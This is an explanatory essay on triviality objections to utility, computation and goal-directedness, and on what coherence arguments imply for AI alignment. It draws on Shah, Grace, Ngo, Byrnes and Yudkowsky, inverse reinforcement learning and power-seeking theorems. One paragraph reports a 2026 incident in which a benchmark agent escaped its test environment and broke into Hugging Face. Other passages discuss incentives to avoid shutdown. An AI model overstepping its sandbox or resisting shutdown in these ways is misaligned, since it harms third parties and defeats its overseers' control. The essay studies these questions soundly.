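# Triviality Objections to Utility, Computation and Goal-Directedness, and What They Mean for AI Alignment

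## What a triviality objection says

A triviality objection is an argument that a concept applies to everything, and so can't distinguish one thing from another. If everything counts as a computer, for example, we learn nothing about a laptop when we learn that it is a computer. Three such objections bear on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They target the claims that an agent maximises a utility function, that a physical system carries out a computation, and that a system has goals. Critics argue that each claim is true of anything, even a rock.

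The objection to computation developed in the philosophy of mind, where many philosophers held that the mind is the software of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces it to Ian Hinckfuss, who imagined a pail of water whose microscopic processes might, by luck, match a human mental program for a moment. Hilary Putnam offered a proof in 1988, and John Searle argued that what an object computes is up to whoever interprets it. In an example from *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, the objection implies that a piece of the Berlin Wall outside a museum runs Microsoft Word.

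AI researchers encountered the objection to utility when they tried to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng found that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since no other action would have earned more. On goals, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already asked what principle could settle whether a thermostat, or a rock rolling down a hill, is an agent.

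### The shared form

All three objections exploit the word "some". To apply a description to a system, an observer needs an interpretation: a rule that assigns parts or behaviour of the system to the terms of the description. The concept then applies if at least one acceptable interpretation works:

*C* applies to *S* if and only if some interpretation in the set *I* fits *S*.

Here *C* is the concept, *S* is the system and *I* is the set of interpretations that the definition allows. Nothing in the formula limits *I*. If the definition allows every interpretation, a critic can take the record of what *S* did and write an interpretation to match it. An interpretation built after the fact to fit one system is a contrived interpretation (usually called "gerrymandered" in the literature). The critic can do the same for any *S*, with a new interpretation each time, so *C* applies to everything.

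A defender of the concept can deny that it applies to everything, or accept that it does but deny that this makes it useless. Computation is the clearest example of why the objection matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if every system performs every computation, then saying that a brain performs one doesn't distinguish it from anything else, and the theory that thinking is computation becomes empty.

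### A blinking lamp

Take a lamp that over three seconds is on, off, on. Perhaps it has a timer inside, perhaps a loose wire.

The lamp maximises a utility function that gives one point for each second in which the lamp does what it actually did, and zero otherwise. Over the three seconds, the lamp scores three points, the maximum possible.

The lamp also runs a three-step computation. If 0 stands for "on" and 1 for "off", the lamp passes through 0, 1, 0. A NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) produces the same sequence when it starts with 0 and takes each output as its next input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same with a rock that warms in the morning sun, labelling its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1.

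It also has the goal of blinking, which it achieves. Abel and colleagues give similar examples: a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

These statements about the lamp are all true, but they rule out very little. Over three seconds the lamp can behave in eight ways, because it can be on or off in each second. "The lamp alternates" is consistent with two of the eight, so it conveys two bits of information if all eight were equally likely to begin with. "The lamp maximises some utility function" is consistent with all eight and conveys zero bits. It also doesn't help predict the fourth second, because the record so far fits both a utility function that rewards darkness in that second and one that rewards light. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes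 the same point about a constant utility function, which values everything equally. Modelling a thing as an agent with such a function leads to no false predictions, but only to predictions without content.

A claim is less vulnerable to a triviality objection when its interpretation is fixed in advance. For example, "The lamp maximises its seconds of light" is substantive but false, because the sequence on, on, on would have produced more seconds of light.

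### Utility and the money pump

Unlike the lamp, the agents that interest alignment researchers take in information from their surroundings. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an agent that receives an observation at each step and then chooses an action. Its history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment. Its policy is a rule that gives its action for every history it might have observed, including those that didn't occur. The lamp's policy would include what it does if someone knocks the table.

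A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better, and an outcome is whatever the function assigns value to. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how likely the action makes them:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

An action with a 75% chance of an outcome worth 8 and a 25% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 6, so it ranks above an action that guarantees an outcome worth 5.

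An outcome can be defined as either the final state of the world (the lamp is on at the end) or a whole history (on, off, on). The scoring rule that made the blinking lamp a perfect maximiser needs whole histories, because if only the final state counts, a lamp that stays on throughout scores the same as one that blinks but is on at the end.

The usual reason given for expecting any agent to maximise expected utility is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept avoidable losses. This is called a coherence argument. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) illustrates the classic case, the money pump, with fruit. Suppose a woman prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay a penny for any swap to a fruit she prefers. Starting with an apple, she pays a trader a penny to swap it for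 a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She has an apple again but three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle. No utility function over fruit fits her preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear than the quince, and the quince than the apple.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the theorem behind the arithmetic. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and Levine lists four conditions on the ranking:

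- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle, as the woman's do;
- continuity: small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals;
- independence: if both lotteries are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the agent's preference between them stays the same.

Given all four, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

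The money pump hurts the woman only because she cares about fruit and pennies. If she values going round the circle of trades, she has bought what she wanted at a penny a trade. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) similarly constructs a utility function for any policy by choosing what the agent is assumed to value.

### Automata, causal models and stances

The debate over computation uses a simple model of a computing machine, the finite-state automaton. It is a finite set of states together with rules that fix which state follows which; richer versions also take inputs and give outputs. The lamp's NOT gate is an automaton with two states, each of which leads to the other. A physical system implements a computation when it carries that computation out. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, defines implementation through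 a mapping from physical states to the automaton's states. If the automaton moves from state P to state Q, then any physical state that maps to P must cause the system to move to one that maps to Q. The causal requirement matters because a lamp can be on and then off without the first state causing the second.

A causal model makes such claims precise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines it as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of others. For a lamp with a timer, the variables might be the timer, the switch and the bulb, where the timer sets the switch and the switch sets the bulb. An intervention overrides one mechanism, for example by holding a variable fixed, and leaves the rest alone. Jamming the switch open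 makes the bulb go dark, but if someone unscrews the bulb, the switch still clicks on. Observation alone would not show that the switch controls the bulb and not the reverse, because in normal operation an open switch and a dark bulb always go together.

For goals, the central idea is Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which means predicting a system from what it consists of, and the design stance, which means predicting it from what its makers meant it to do. An electrician can predict the lamp's behavior from its wiring, and its owner can predict it from the word "blinker" on the box. Assuming that the lamp desires to blink improves neither prediction. Levine agrees that talk of goals is useless for calculators and compilers, but finds it more and more useful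 for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

Alignment research uses these concepts for three purposes. The first is to predict how advanced AI will act. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a line of thought on which coherence arguments give a reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals consistently. The second is to find the algorithm inside a trained neural network, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers often do this by checking that interventions on a simple causal model match interventions on the network. This relation is called causal abstraction, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) offers a proof that it becomes vacuous if researchers may recode the network's internal values however they like. The third is to test whether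 a system has goals, and which ones, since the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, in Levine's example. The worry is that a test would attribute goals to too many things. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the case of a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so it behaves exactly as a perfect cheese-seeker would in the same position.

### Three ways out

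Since the objections depend on an unrestricted set of interpretations, one remedy is to restrict it. A theory of implementation might admit only groupings of physically similar states, and a theory of agency only utility functions over final states. But the restriction must exclude enough to block the objection, and some that look severe do not. Suppose a utility function for the lamp may depend only on the number of lit seconds. On, off, on still maximises a function that peaks at two, and each of the other seven sequences maximises a function that peaks at its own count. If the function must also rank more light as always better, only on, on, on survives. Anyone who proposes a restriction must also justify it. Chalmers rejects Putnam's conclusion, but he does not base his case on excluding "unnatural" physical states, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural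 states that could support it.

Another remedy is to require the interpretation to hold in cases that did not occur. A lamp with a timer and a lamp with a loose wire can have the same record of turning on and off. But if someone had switched the first lamp off a second early, a suitable timer would have turned it on again one second later, as a NOT gate should, while the second lamp might not have come back on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the warming rock on these grounds, because at the same temperature in the evening it might well have cooled. This requirement has much less force against the utility objection, because a policy already specifies what the agent would do after every possible history. Shah builds his utility function from the whole policy, so the function fits the cases that never happened as well as the ones that did.

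The remaining option is to allow every interpretation but penalize complicated ones, usually by description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given language. Suppose two lamps each run for a million seconds, one alternating and one flickering at random. "Reward alternation" takes a few words. A utility function that rewards exactly the random sequence has to contain that sequence, which takes about a million bits, so it is no shorter than a list of what the lamp did. A length penalty counts against contrived interpretations like this one, but not against the constant utility function, which is shorter than either and fits both lamps perfectly. The penalty therefore has to be combined with some credit for predicting what the system does. Description length also depends on the language chosen, and the second lamp's utility function would be short in a language with a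 one-word name for the random sequence.

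## The case that every behaviour maximises some utility function

In a 2018 post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objects that everything looks like an expected utility maximiser, not just a superintelligent AI. He was responding to the inference that superintelligent AI will be dangerous because coherence arguments show it will maximise expected utility, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous. He thinks this inference is too quick, but he accepts its first step. A superintelligent agent could notice any exploitable mistake that people could notice, so people could not catch it making one, and it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser.

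### A utility function for any policy

Shah assumes that we know an agent's whole policy, and builds a utility function from it:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the most any agent can score, so the policy maximises U. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy is, so it works for every policy.

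A robot twitches left, right, left and then stops, regardless of its surroundings or what has happened before. With two options at each of three steps, there are eight possible sequences. One utility function gives a point for each twitch that matches the robot's sequence, so left, right, left scores three and the other seven sequences score less. A cruder function assigns 1 to left, right, left as a whole and 0 to every other sequence. The robot maximises both functions perfectly. If it had twitched right three times, we could have made that behaviour optimal by assigning 1 to right, right, right instead.

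The cruder version comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed to align AI agents by learning a reward function from human feedback. To show that at least one reward function would produce the right behaviour, they took *H* to be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history was in *H*. Writing this function down requires already knowing which behaviour is wanted. They called the example trivial and listed what it leaves open, such as whether a reward model could represent the function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

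One of the paper's co-authors commented on Shah's post that the two versions can differ when an agent's actions affect how long its run lasts. Suppose twitching left at the first step pulls out the robot's power cable. If the robot follows its policy, it scores one point and the run ends. If it twitches right instead, it loses the first point but stays powered, and could then collect two points by twitching right and left on schedule. The robot's actual policy therefore no longer maximises Shah's step-by-step function. The co-author proposed giving zero at every step after the first deviation, so that twitching right at the start scores nothing in total and the actual policy is best again. Shah replied that he had assumed runs that never end, for which either version works.

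Another commenter calls the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

### Why the axioms do not exclude it

In a deterministic world, a twitching robot's behaviour is consistent with all four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Two of them, continuity and independence, restrict how an agent treats probabilities, so they have nothing to restrict when each action leads to one history for certain. The other two, completeness and transitivity, are easy to satisfy. The robot produced one history out of eight. If we rank that history first and the other seven equal second, the ranking is complete and transitive. AI Impacts concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, because the agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

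Shah does think the theorem is useful for telling an agent that already has probabilities and a preference ordering how to act on them. He finds this fairly uninteresting when the outcomes are whole histories, and potentially more interesting when they are snapshots of the world at one time. But he doubts snapshots can capture everything people care about. A voter, for example, may care whether an election was fair as well as who holds office afterwards. Shah also sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be restricted to snapshots.

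### The fruit cycle, described more finely

The woman who pays a penny for each swap of fruit seems a harder case, because her preferences run in a circle. But the circle depends on treating every apple as the same outcome. Suppose that an apple she could have had a pear instead of is one outcome, and an apple she could have had a quince instead of is another. We can then assign these utilities:

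| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Apple, when the alternative is a pear | 4 |
| Pear | 3 |
| Quince | 2 |
| Apple, when the alternative is a quince | 1 |

Offered two fruits at a time, she takes an apple over a pear (4 points against 3), a pear over a quince (3 against 2), and a quince over an apple (2 against 1). Each trade gains her a point, so all her trades are sensible if a point is worth more than a penny to her. She even gains from a full circle of trades, which starts with an apple worth 1 and ends when she trades a pear for an apple worth 4. Oddly, when the trader next offers her a quince, the offer alone lowers the value of her apple back to 1.

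*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives this recipe for any three options in a cycle. The recipe extends to any number of options if each outcome includes the full list of alternatives. The utility function then assigns 1 to whatever the agent picks from a list and 0 to the rest. This is Shah's construction with a list of alternatives in place of a history.

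Philosophers had found the problem decades before Shah. He later came across James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996), which he says contains basically all the technical content of his post. Dreier asks what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of how people ought to act. In a passage that Shah quotes, Dreier warns against reading the theory as advice to maximise expected utility, because you have no utility function to maximise if your preferences violate the axioms, and you are already maximising one if they satisfy them. He advises attending to the axioms instead.

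That advice is empty if the axioms forbid nothing, a possibility John Broome raised in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He starts from the view, named after David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans think no combination of preferences is irrational either, while moderate Humeans think some are, such as preferences that run in a circle. Coherence arguments fit the moderate view, since they criticise preferences only for being inconsistent with each other. Broome argues that the moderate view becomes the same as the extreme one if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like.

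His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Most people would let Maurice count "home" and "home as a coward" as different outcomes, which removes the cycle from his preferences. Filipović contrasts him with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates certain shares when he sees them next to certain others. Herb seems irrational, but counting "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as a separate outcome removes his cycle too.

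Broome proposes to separate the two men by counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, but the name of the rejected share presumably is not. This blocks the recipe, but a Humean cannot accept it, because it means that some preferences are irrational on their own. Dreier tried to avoid this implication by asking whether Maurice really cares about the comparison. For instance, would he rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering? He can never face that choice, but his answer would show whether he distinguishes between two kinds of staying at home.

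Filipović thinks every such attempt fails. Suppose Maurice's reason is that he would feel silly, rather than cowardly, spending the day at home watching a documentary about mountains. We must already know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about feeling silly before we can decide whether it makes "home" a different outcome. And if his feeling silly counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred should not. Filipović would rather give up fine-grained descriptions of outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in only some kinds of decision.

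This dispute matters to Shah's argument because the twitching robot is in the same position as Herb. To exclude the robot's utility function, someone has to argue that an agent cannot care about an exact sequence of twitches. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

### The zero reward

A similar result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They identified the large size of this set as a key difficulty and called it degeneracy.

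A reward of zero in every state explains any policy, because all policies tie under it. The same is true of a reward of five in every state. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the reward functions that explain a policy as the solutions of a linear system, which zero always solves. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which changes the scale much as a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius does. The zero reward is worse, because it erases every difference between good and bad states.

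Allowing only utility functions over states rules out Shah's function but not the zero reward. Shah's function has to depend on whole histories to single out one policy. The zero reward is already a function of states, and it makes every policy optimal. Anyone who answers Shah with this restriction therefore needs another reason to exclude the zero reward.

Ng and Russell responded by looking for the reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. This rules out the zero reward, which makes no policy worse than any other. Computers can solve the resulting problem efficiently, and the method worked on simple tasks. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a popular introduction, likewise sets the zero reward aside as a silly solution, in favour of one that captures something about the task. But Ng and Russell assume that the observed behaviour is optimal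 for some reward. Their method helps to choose among reward functions for an agent that has one, and was not designed to establish that a twitching robot has one.

Amin and Singh show that watching an agent in several environments can reduce the uncertainty about its reward. But no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent with a constant reward is indifferent to everything and may act exactly as an agent with a real goal would.

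Recent work still faces this difficulty. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common approach in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for a driver might be speed and distance from the kerb. The researcher looks for weights whose optimal policy has the same expected feature values as the expert's policy. If all the weights are zero, every way of driving is optimal, including the expert's, and the paper calls the problem "inherently ill-posed".

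### What Shah concludes

If every policy maximises some utility function, we can't infer that an AI pursues goals from the fact that it maximises one. Shah concludes that coherence theorems alone imply neither goal-directed behaviour nor danger from AI. An argument for either conclusion needs a further premise about what the AI values or how people will build it.

Shah's examples include the twitching robot and an agent that always takes the action starting with the letter "A". Neither seems to pursue a goal, and Shah sees no particular way to exploit them. He adds that such an agent could in principle be intelligent, since it might predict the world accurately and know how to change it without using that knowledge to choose its actions. Shah "wholeheartedly" agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but points out that this is a fact about people and doesn't follow from any theorem.

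One reader objected that a twitching agent could still be dangerous, since it might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligence trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat. But motors connected to a random number generator would not be a threat, and would do nothing to prevent their own breakdown. We can describe both systems as expected utility maximisers, so we cannot use that description to determine which one is dangerous.

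Shah makes a similar point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If a designer meant to assign 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but accidentally assigned 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the worst result would be a stubbed toe. The worry is much more plausible when the error is in a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. But utility functions built from such concepts are a small, special class, and the theorems give no reason to expect an AI's utility function to belong to it.

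Shah's argument leaves open whether AI will have goals. His post sets aside arguments that start from facts about the people who build AI, and he has since written that we are likely to build goal-directed agents. He would also expect an AI that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that fits inside a machine must be fairly simple. A year after the post, he summed it up as a claim that arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems.

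A reviewer of Shah's post objected that its argument works less well once we specify a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in circumstances that never arise. Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation is then "not vacuous", and said he might change the title to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk". He thought the post would otherwise stay much the same, because the argument he was attacking assumes only that an AI is intelligent, and we can't derive its counterfactual behaviour from that.

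The concession seems inconsistent with his own construction, which already covers histories that never occur. If someone ties down the robot's left side and it twitches against the rope, the function assigns a point to that too. Counterfactual behaviour constrains the utility function only if we also require the agent to value the same result equally in different circumstances. Under that requirement, if the tied robot doesn't look for another way to move left, this could count against the claim that it wants to move left.

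## The case that coherence still constrains agents that care about outcomes

Shah's utility function can fit any behavior because it lets an agent care about anything, including the exact order of its own twitches. Defenders of coherence arguments reply that something will limit what a real AI system cares about, and that coherence will then constrain its behavior, but they disagree about what sets the limit.

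### What training rewards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing introduced many alignment researchers to coherence arguments, replied to Shah in a comment under the original post in the second half of 2026. He thinks Shah missed how the argument works. A trader can in theory money-pump an agent with circular preferences, but in practice AI developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. Yudkowsky says that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. He thinks evolution did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they rank their desires. An AI could in principle overwhelmingly prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference.

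Suppose an agent trains in a maze where reaching the exit earns 1 point, reduced by 10% for each step taken. An agent that walks straight out in six steps scores 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If it first walks a four-step loop, it scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and if it loops forever, it scores 0. Training therefore favours the direct route. But if the exit is worth 1 point however long the agent takes, the six-step and ten-step routes score the same, and training does nothing to remove the loop. The pressure that Yudkowsky describes therefore exists only where waste lowers the score.

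Yudkowsky's real-world example is an incident from July 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that an agent running on OpenAI models pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to escape. The incident is good evidence that a trained system can pursue a result through many steps, but it doesn't show that the system cares only about results.

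Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument needs two parts. The first is a reason why the agent would care about outcomes. The second is the claim that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in ways that worry people, such as seizing resources. Shah's point, according to Byrnes, is only that the first part can't be left out. An agent that wanted to avoid all planning and act at random, for example, could satisfy that desire perfectly without threatening anyone.

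Developers already train models by rewarding them for reaching answers that a program can check, and Byrnes accepts this as a valid reason to expect the models to care about outcomes. He even has a "very strong default expectation" that powerful AIs will care about almost nothing else. But he knows of no theorem that rules out AIs that also care about other things, and he thinks this leaves important room for alignment research. He criticises Yudkowsky's earlier writing for assuming, without argument, that agents care about outcomes.

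Another participant objected that "coherence arguments" has always been a broad label that covers arguments about training like Yudkowsky's. Byrnes replied with the example of a classroom of teenagers who play a pretend stock market. They love making prices spell out their favourite funny numbers and don't care about ending with the most fake money, so their market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The objector answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever trades coherently. That is plausible for a market, where traders who lose money also lose influence. The comparable claim for AI is that training or competition removes systems that don't care about outcomes. This is again a claim about the world, not about the axioms.

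Yudkowsky's comment therefore gives a reason to expect goals, but does not refute Shah, who had set aside arguments from how people build AI. The strength of that reason depends on what developers grade. An automatic check on a programming task rewards the final result. A person rating a chatbot's reply may also reward politeness or honesty along the way, which are features of the history rather than the final result.

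### A pressure on preferences that already exist

Training is one possible source of pressure towards coherence, and Grace argues that an agent's own preferences can be another. She accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks Shah's critics and supporters should ask which behaviours are probable, not which are logically possible, because coherence may still make some much more likely than others. She adds that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behaviour.

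Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, and can't attend the morning classes that justified the upgrade. An observer could say the assistant wanted this sequence, or that it likes prices whose prime factors have a large sum. But suppose that inside, it wants its user to have a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, so it has a reason to change.

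Grace anticipates the objection that "preferences" may be nothing more than behaviour. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. She thinks an agent's internal mechanisms can conflict similarly, and that resolving the conflict will change what the agent does.

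The shift towards coherence could happen without the agent noticing, because its makers might correct it or more coherent competitors might displace it. Grace expects the resulting agent to resemble the original, with less internal conflict. For example, an agent that swaps a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to resolve the inconsistency by developing an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin, or a preference for one exact sequence of red and blue balls. Because the more coherent agent wastes less, it also pursues its goals more effectively. By contrast, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans wastes money because each undoes the work of the last.

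Grace points out, however, that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, so it has no internal pressure to change. Its owner might still push it to change. If she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have done badly. Grace also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, although she notes that well-designed machines have sometimes quickly achieved what took humans that long. AI Impacts likewise finds only a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, in systems that already have some minimal goal-directedness.

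Shah largely agreed. He thinks the argument works if an agent already cares about things and those things are likely to be simple. He objected to the earlier step from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything, and could imagine a superintelligent expert system that didn't. In their exchange, Grace described a gradient of goal-directedness with a force that pulls systems up it. The force probably vanishes at the bottom of the gradient, and it doesn't act on a robot whose motors run on random numbers. Neither Grace nor Shah knew how strong it was further up.

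### What coherence means for a real agent

Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, thinks this agreement hides a deeper problem. Grace relies on internal preferences but doesn't say how to find them. She comes closest in a footnote, where she describes a preference as something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This describes behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo says he doesn't know what it means to claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become expected utility maximisers, and he doubts that anyone else does. He doesn't say the claim is false.

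Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. A mathematician could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Another commenter replied that a theorem showing doctors how to allocate treatment with such numbers would be a great achievement, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that the numbers might help doctors set priorities. But he would worry about an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points, because the concept doesn't describe cells or metabolism. He thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

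Ngo had set out the technical difficulties in 2019. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, over hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities, but observers of a real agent see a series of actions over time, chosen with imperfect information. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about where she is, but perhaps not if she cares about whole journeys, because she may have enjoyed the round trip.

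Restricting her to preferences about states of the world doesn't settle whether she is consistent. She might be indifferent between all three cities, which would make every route equally good. She might have believed that San Jose would be under a spell until she visited Berkeley, and an observer who can attribute any beliefs to her can justify almost anything she does. She also never returns to quite the same state, since she is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. People ignore such differences when they judge each other's consistency, but Ngo argues that the axioms don't specify which differences to ignore.

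One way round this is to consider how useful the description is to an observer. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), proposes that a system is goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser. It is far easier to predict a chess program by asking what you would do if you wanted to win than by working through its source code by hand. Nobody predicts a bottle cap by asking what it wants. Knowing that the twitching robot maximises the utility of whatever it does doesn't help you predict it either, and Fernandez compares this to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it. He also offers a version based on the shortest program that predicts the system.

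This test separates chess programs from twitching robots, but Shah replied that it can't support an argument for AI risk. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, and that doesn't make the laptops dangerous. A mouse would pass the test too. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes, which would explain why mice are harmless. A further objection is that the test would be of little practical use. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out what it does and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably answer directly whether it will deceive us.

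### How much depends on the outcomes

Some of this disagreement can be settled mathematically, at least for simple environments. Grace suggested that coherence might make certain behaviours more likely without making any impossible. Whether coherence has this effect depends heavily on what counts as an outcome, as a small example shows.

A robot stands on a landing and presses a button twice, choosing red or green each time. If it presses red first, the door locks permanently and the second press does nothing. If it presses green first, the door opens and the second press sends it to a room.

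| First press | Second press | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Landing |
| Red | Green | Landing |
| Green | Red | Kitchen |
| Green | Green | Garden |

Suppose first that the robot cares only about where it ends up. We can assign utilities of 1, 2 and 3 to the landing, kitchen and garden in six ways. The landing gets the 3 in two of them, so in the other four the robot does best to open the door. Now suppose it cares about the full sequence of presses. There are four histories, two beginning with each colour, so exactly half of all rankings put a history that begins with green on top, and the majority in favour of opening the door disappears.

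The difference between ranking final states and ranking histories grows with the number of options. If the robot had ten buttons for the second press and the open door led to ten rooms, opening the door would be best under ten in every eleven rankings of final states. It would still be best under half the rankings of histories, because ten histories would follow each first press.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) shuffles rewards among states to prove that, in environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being switched off. Alex Turner's post from the same year, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, applies this result to coherence. Coherent preferences over states are evidence that an agent will try to stay operational, but we can't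 infer anything about what an agent will do from the coherence of its preferences over histories of actions and observations.

These results also make the zero reward less significant. It is still a legitimate reward function over states, and it still makes every policy optimal, but it is one function among a vast number. Turner's results are weaker evidence about trained AIs because they treat every shuffled version of a reward function alike, and developers don't choose what an AI values by shuffling. If training favours AIs that like to stay on the landing, we can't infer much about what those AIs will do from the fact that most rankings favour opening the door.

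Restricting outcomes to states also makes some tasks impossible to express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

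A guard alternates between two rooms, turning left or right in each. The task is to turn the same way in both rooms, either left or right. There are four rewards: for left in room A, right in room A, left in room B and right in room B. Together, the two acceptable policies, left-left and right-right, collect each reward once per round. So do the two unacceptable ones, left-right and right-left. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

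The problem goes away if the state includes the guard's previous turn, since we can then give a point for repeating it. But each such addition makes states more like histories, and a state that records everything the guard has ever done makes Shah's construction possible again. Ngo gives examples of goals people actually have that depend on some history. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just the last note with a false memory of playing the rest.

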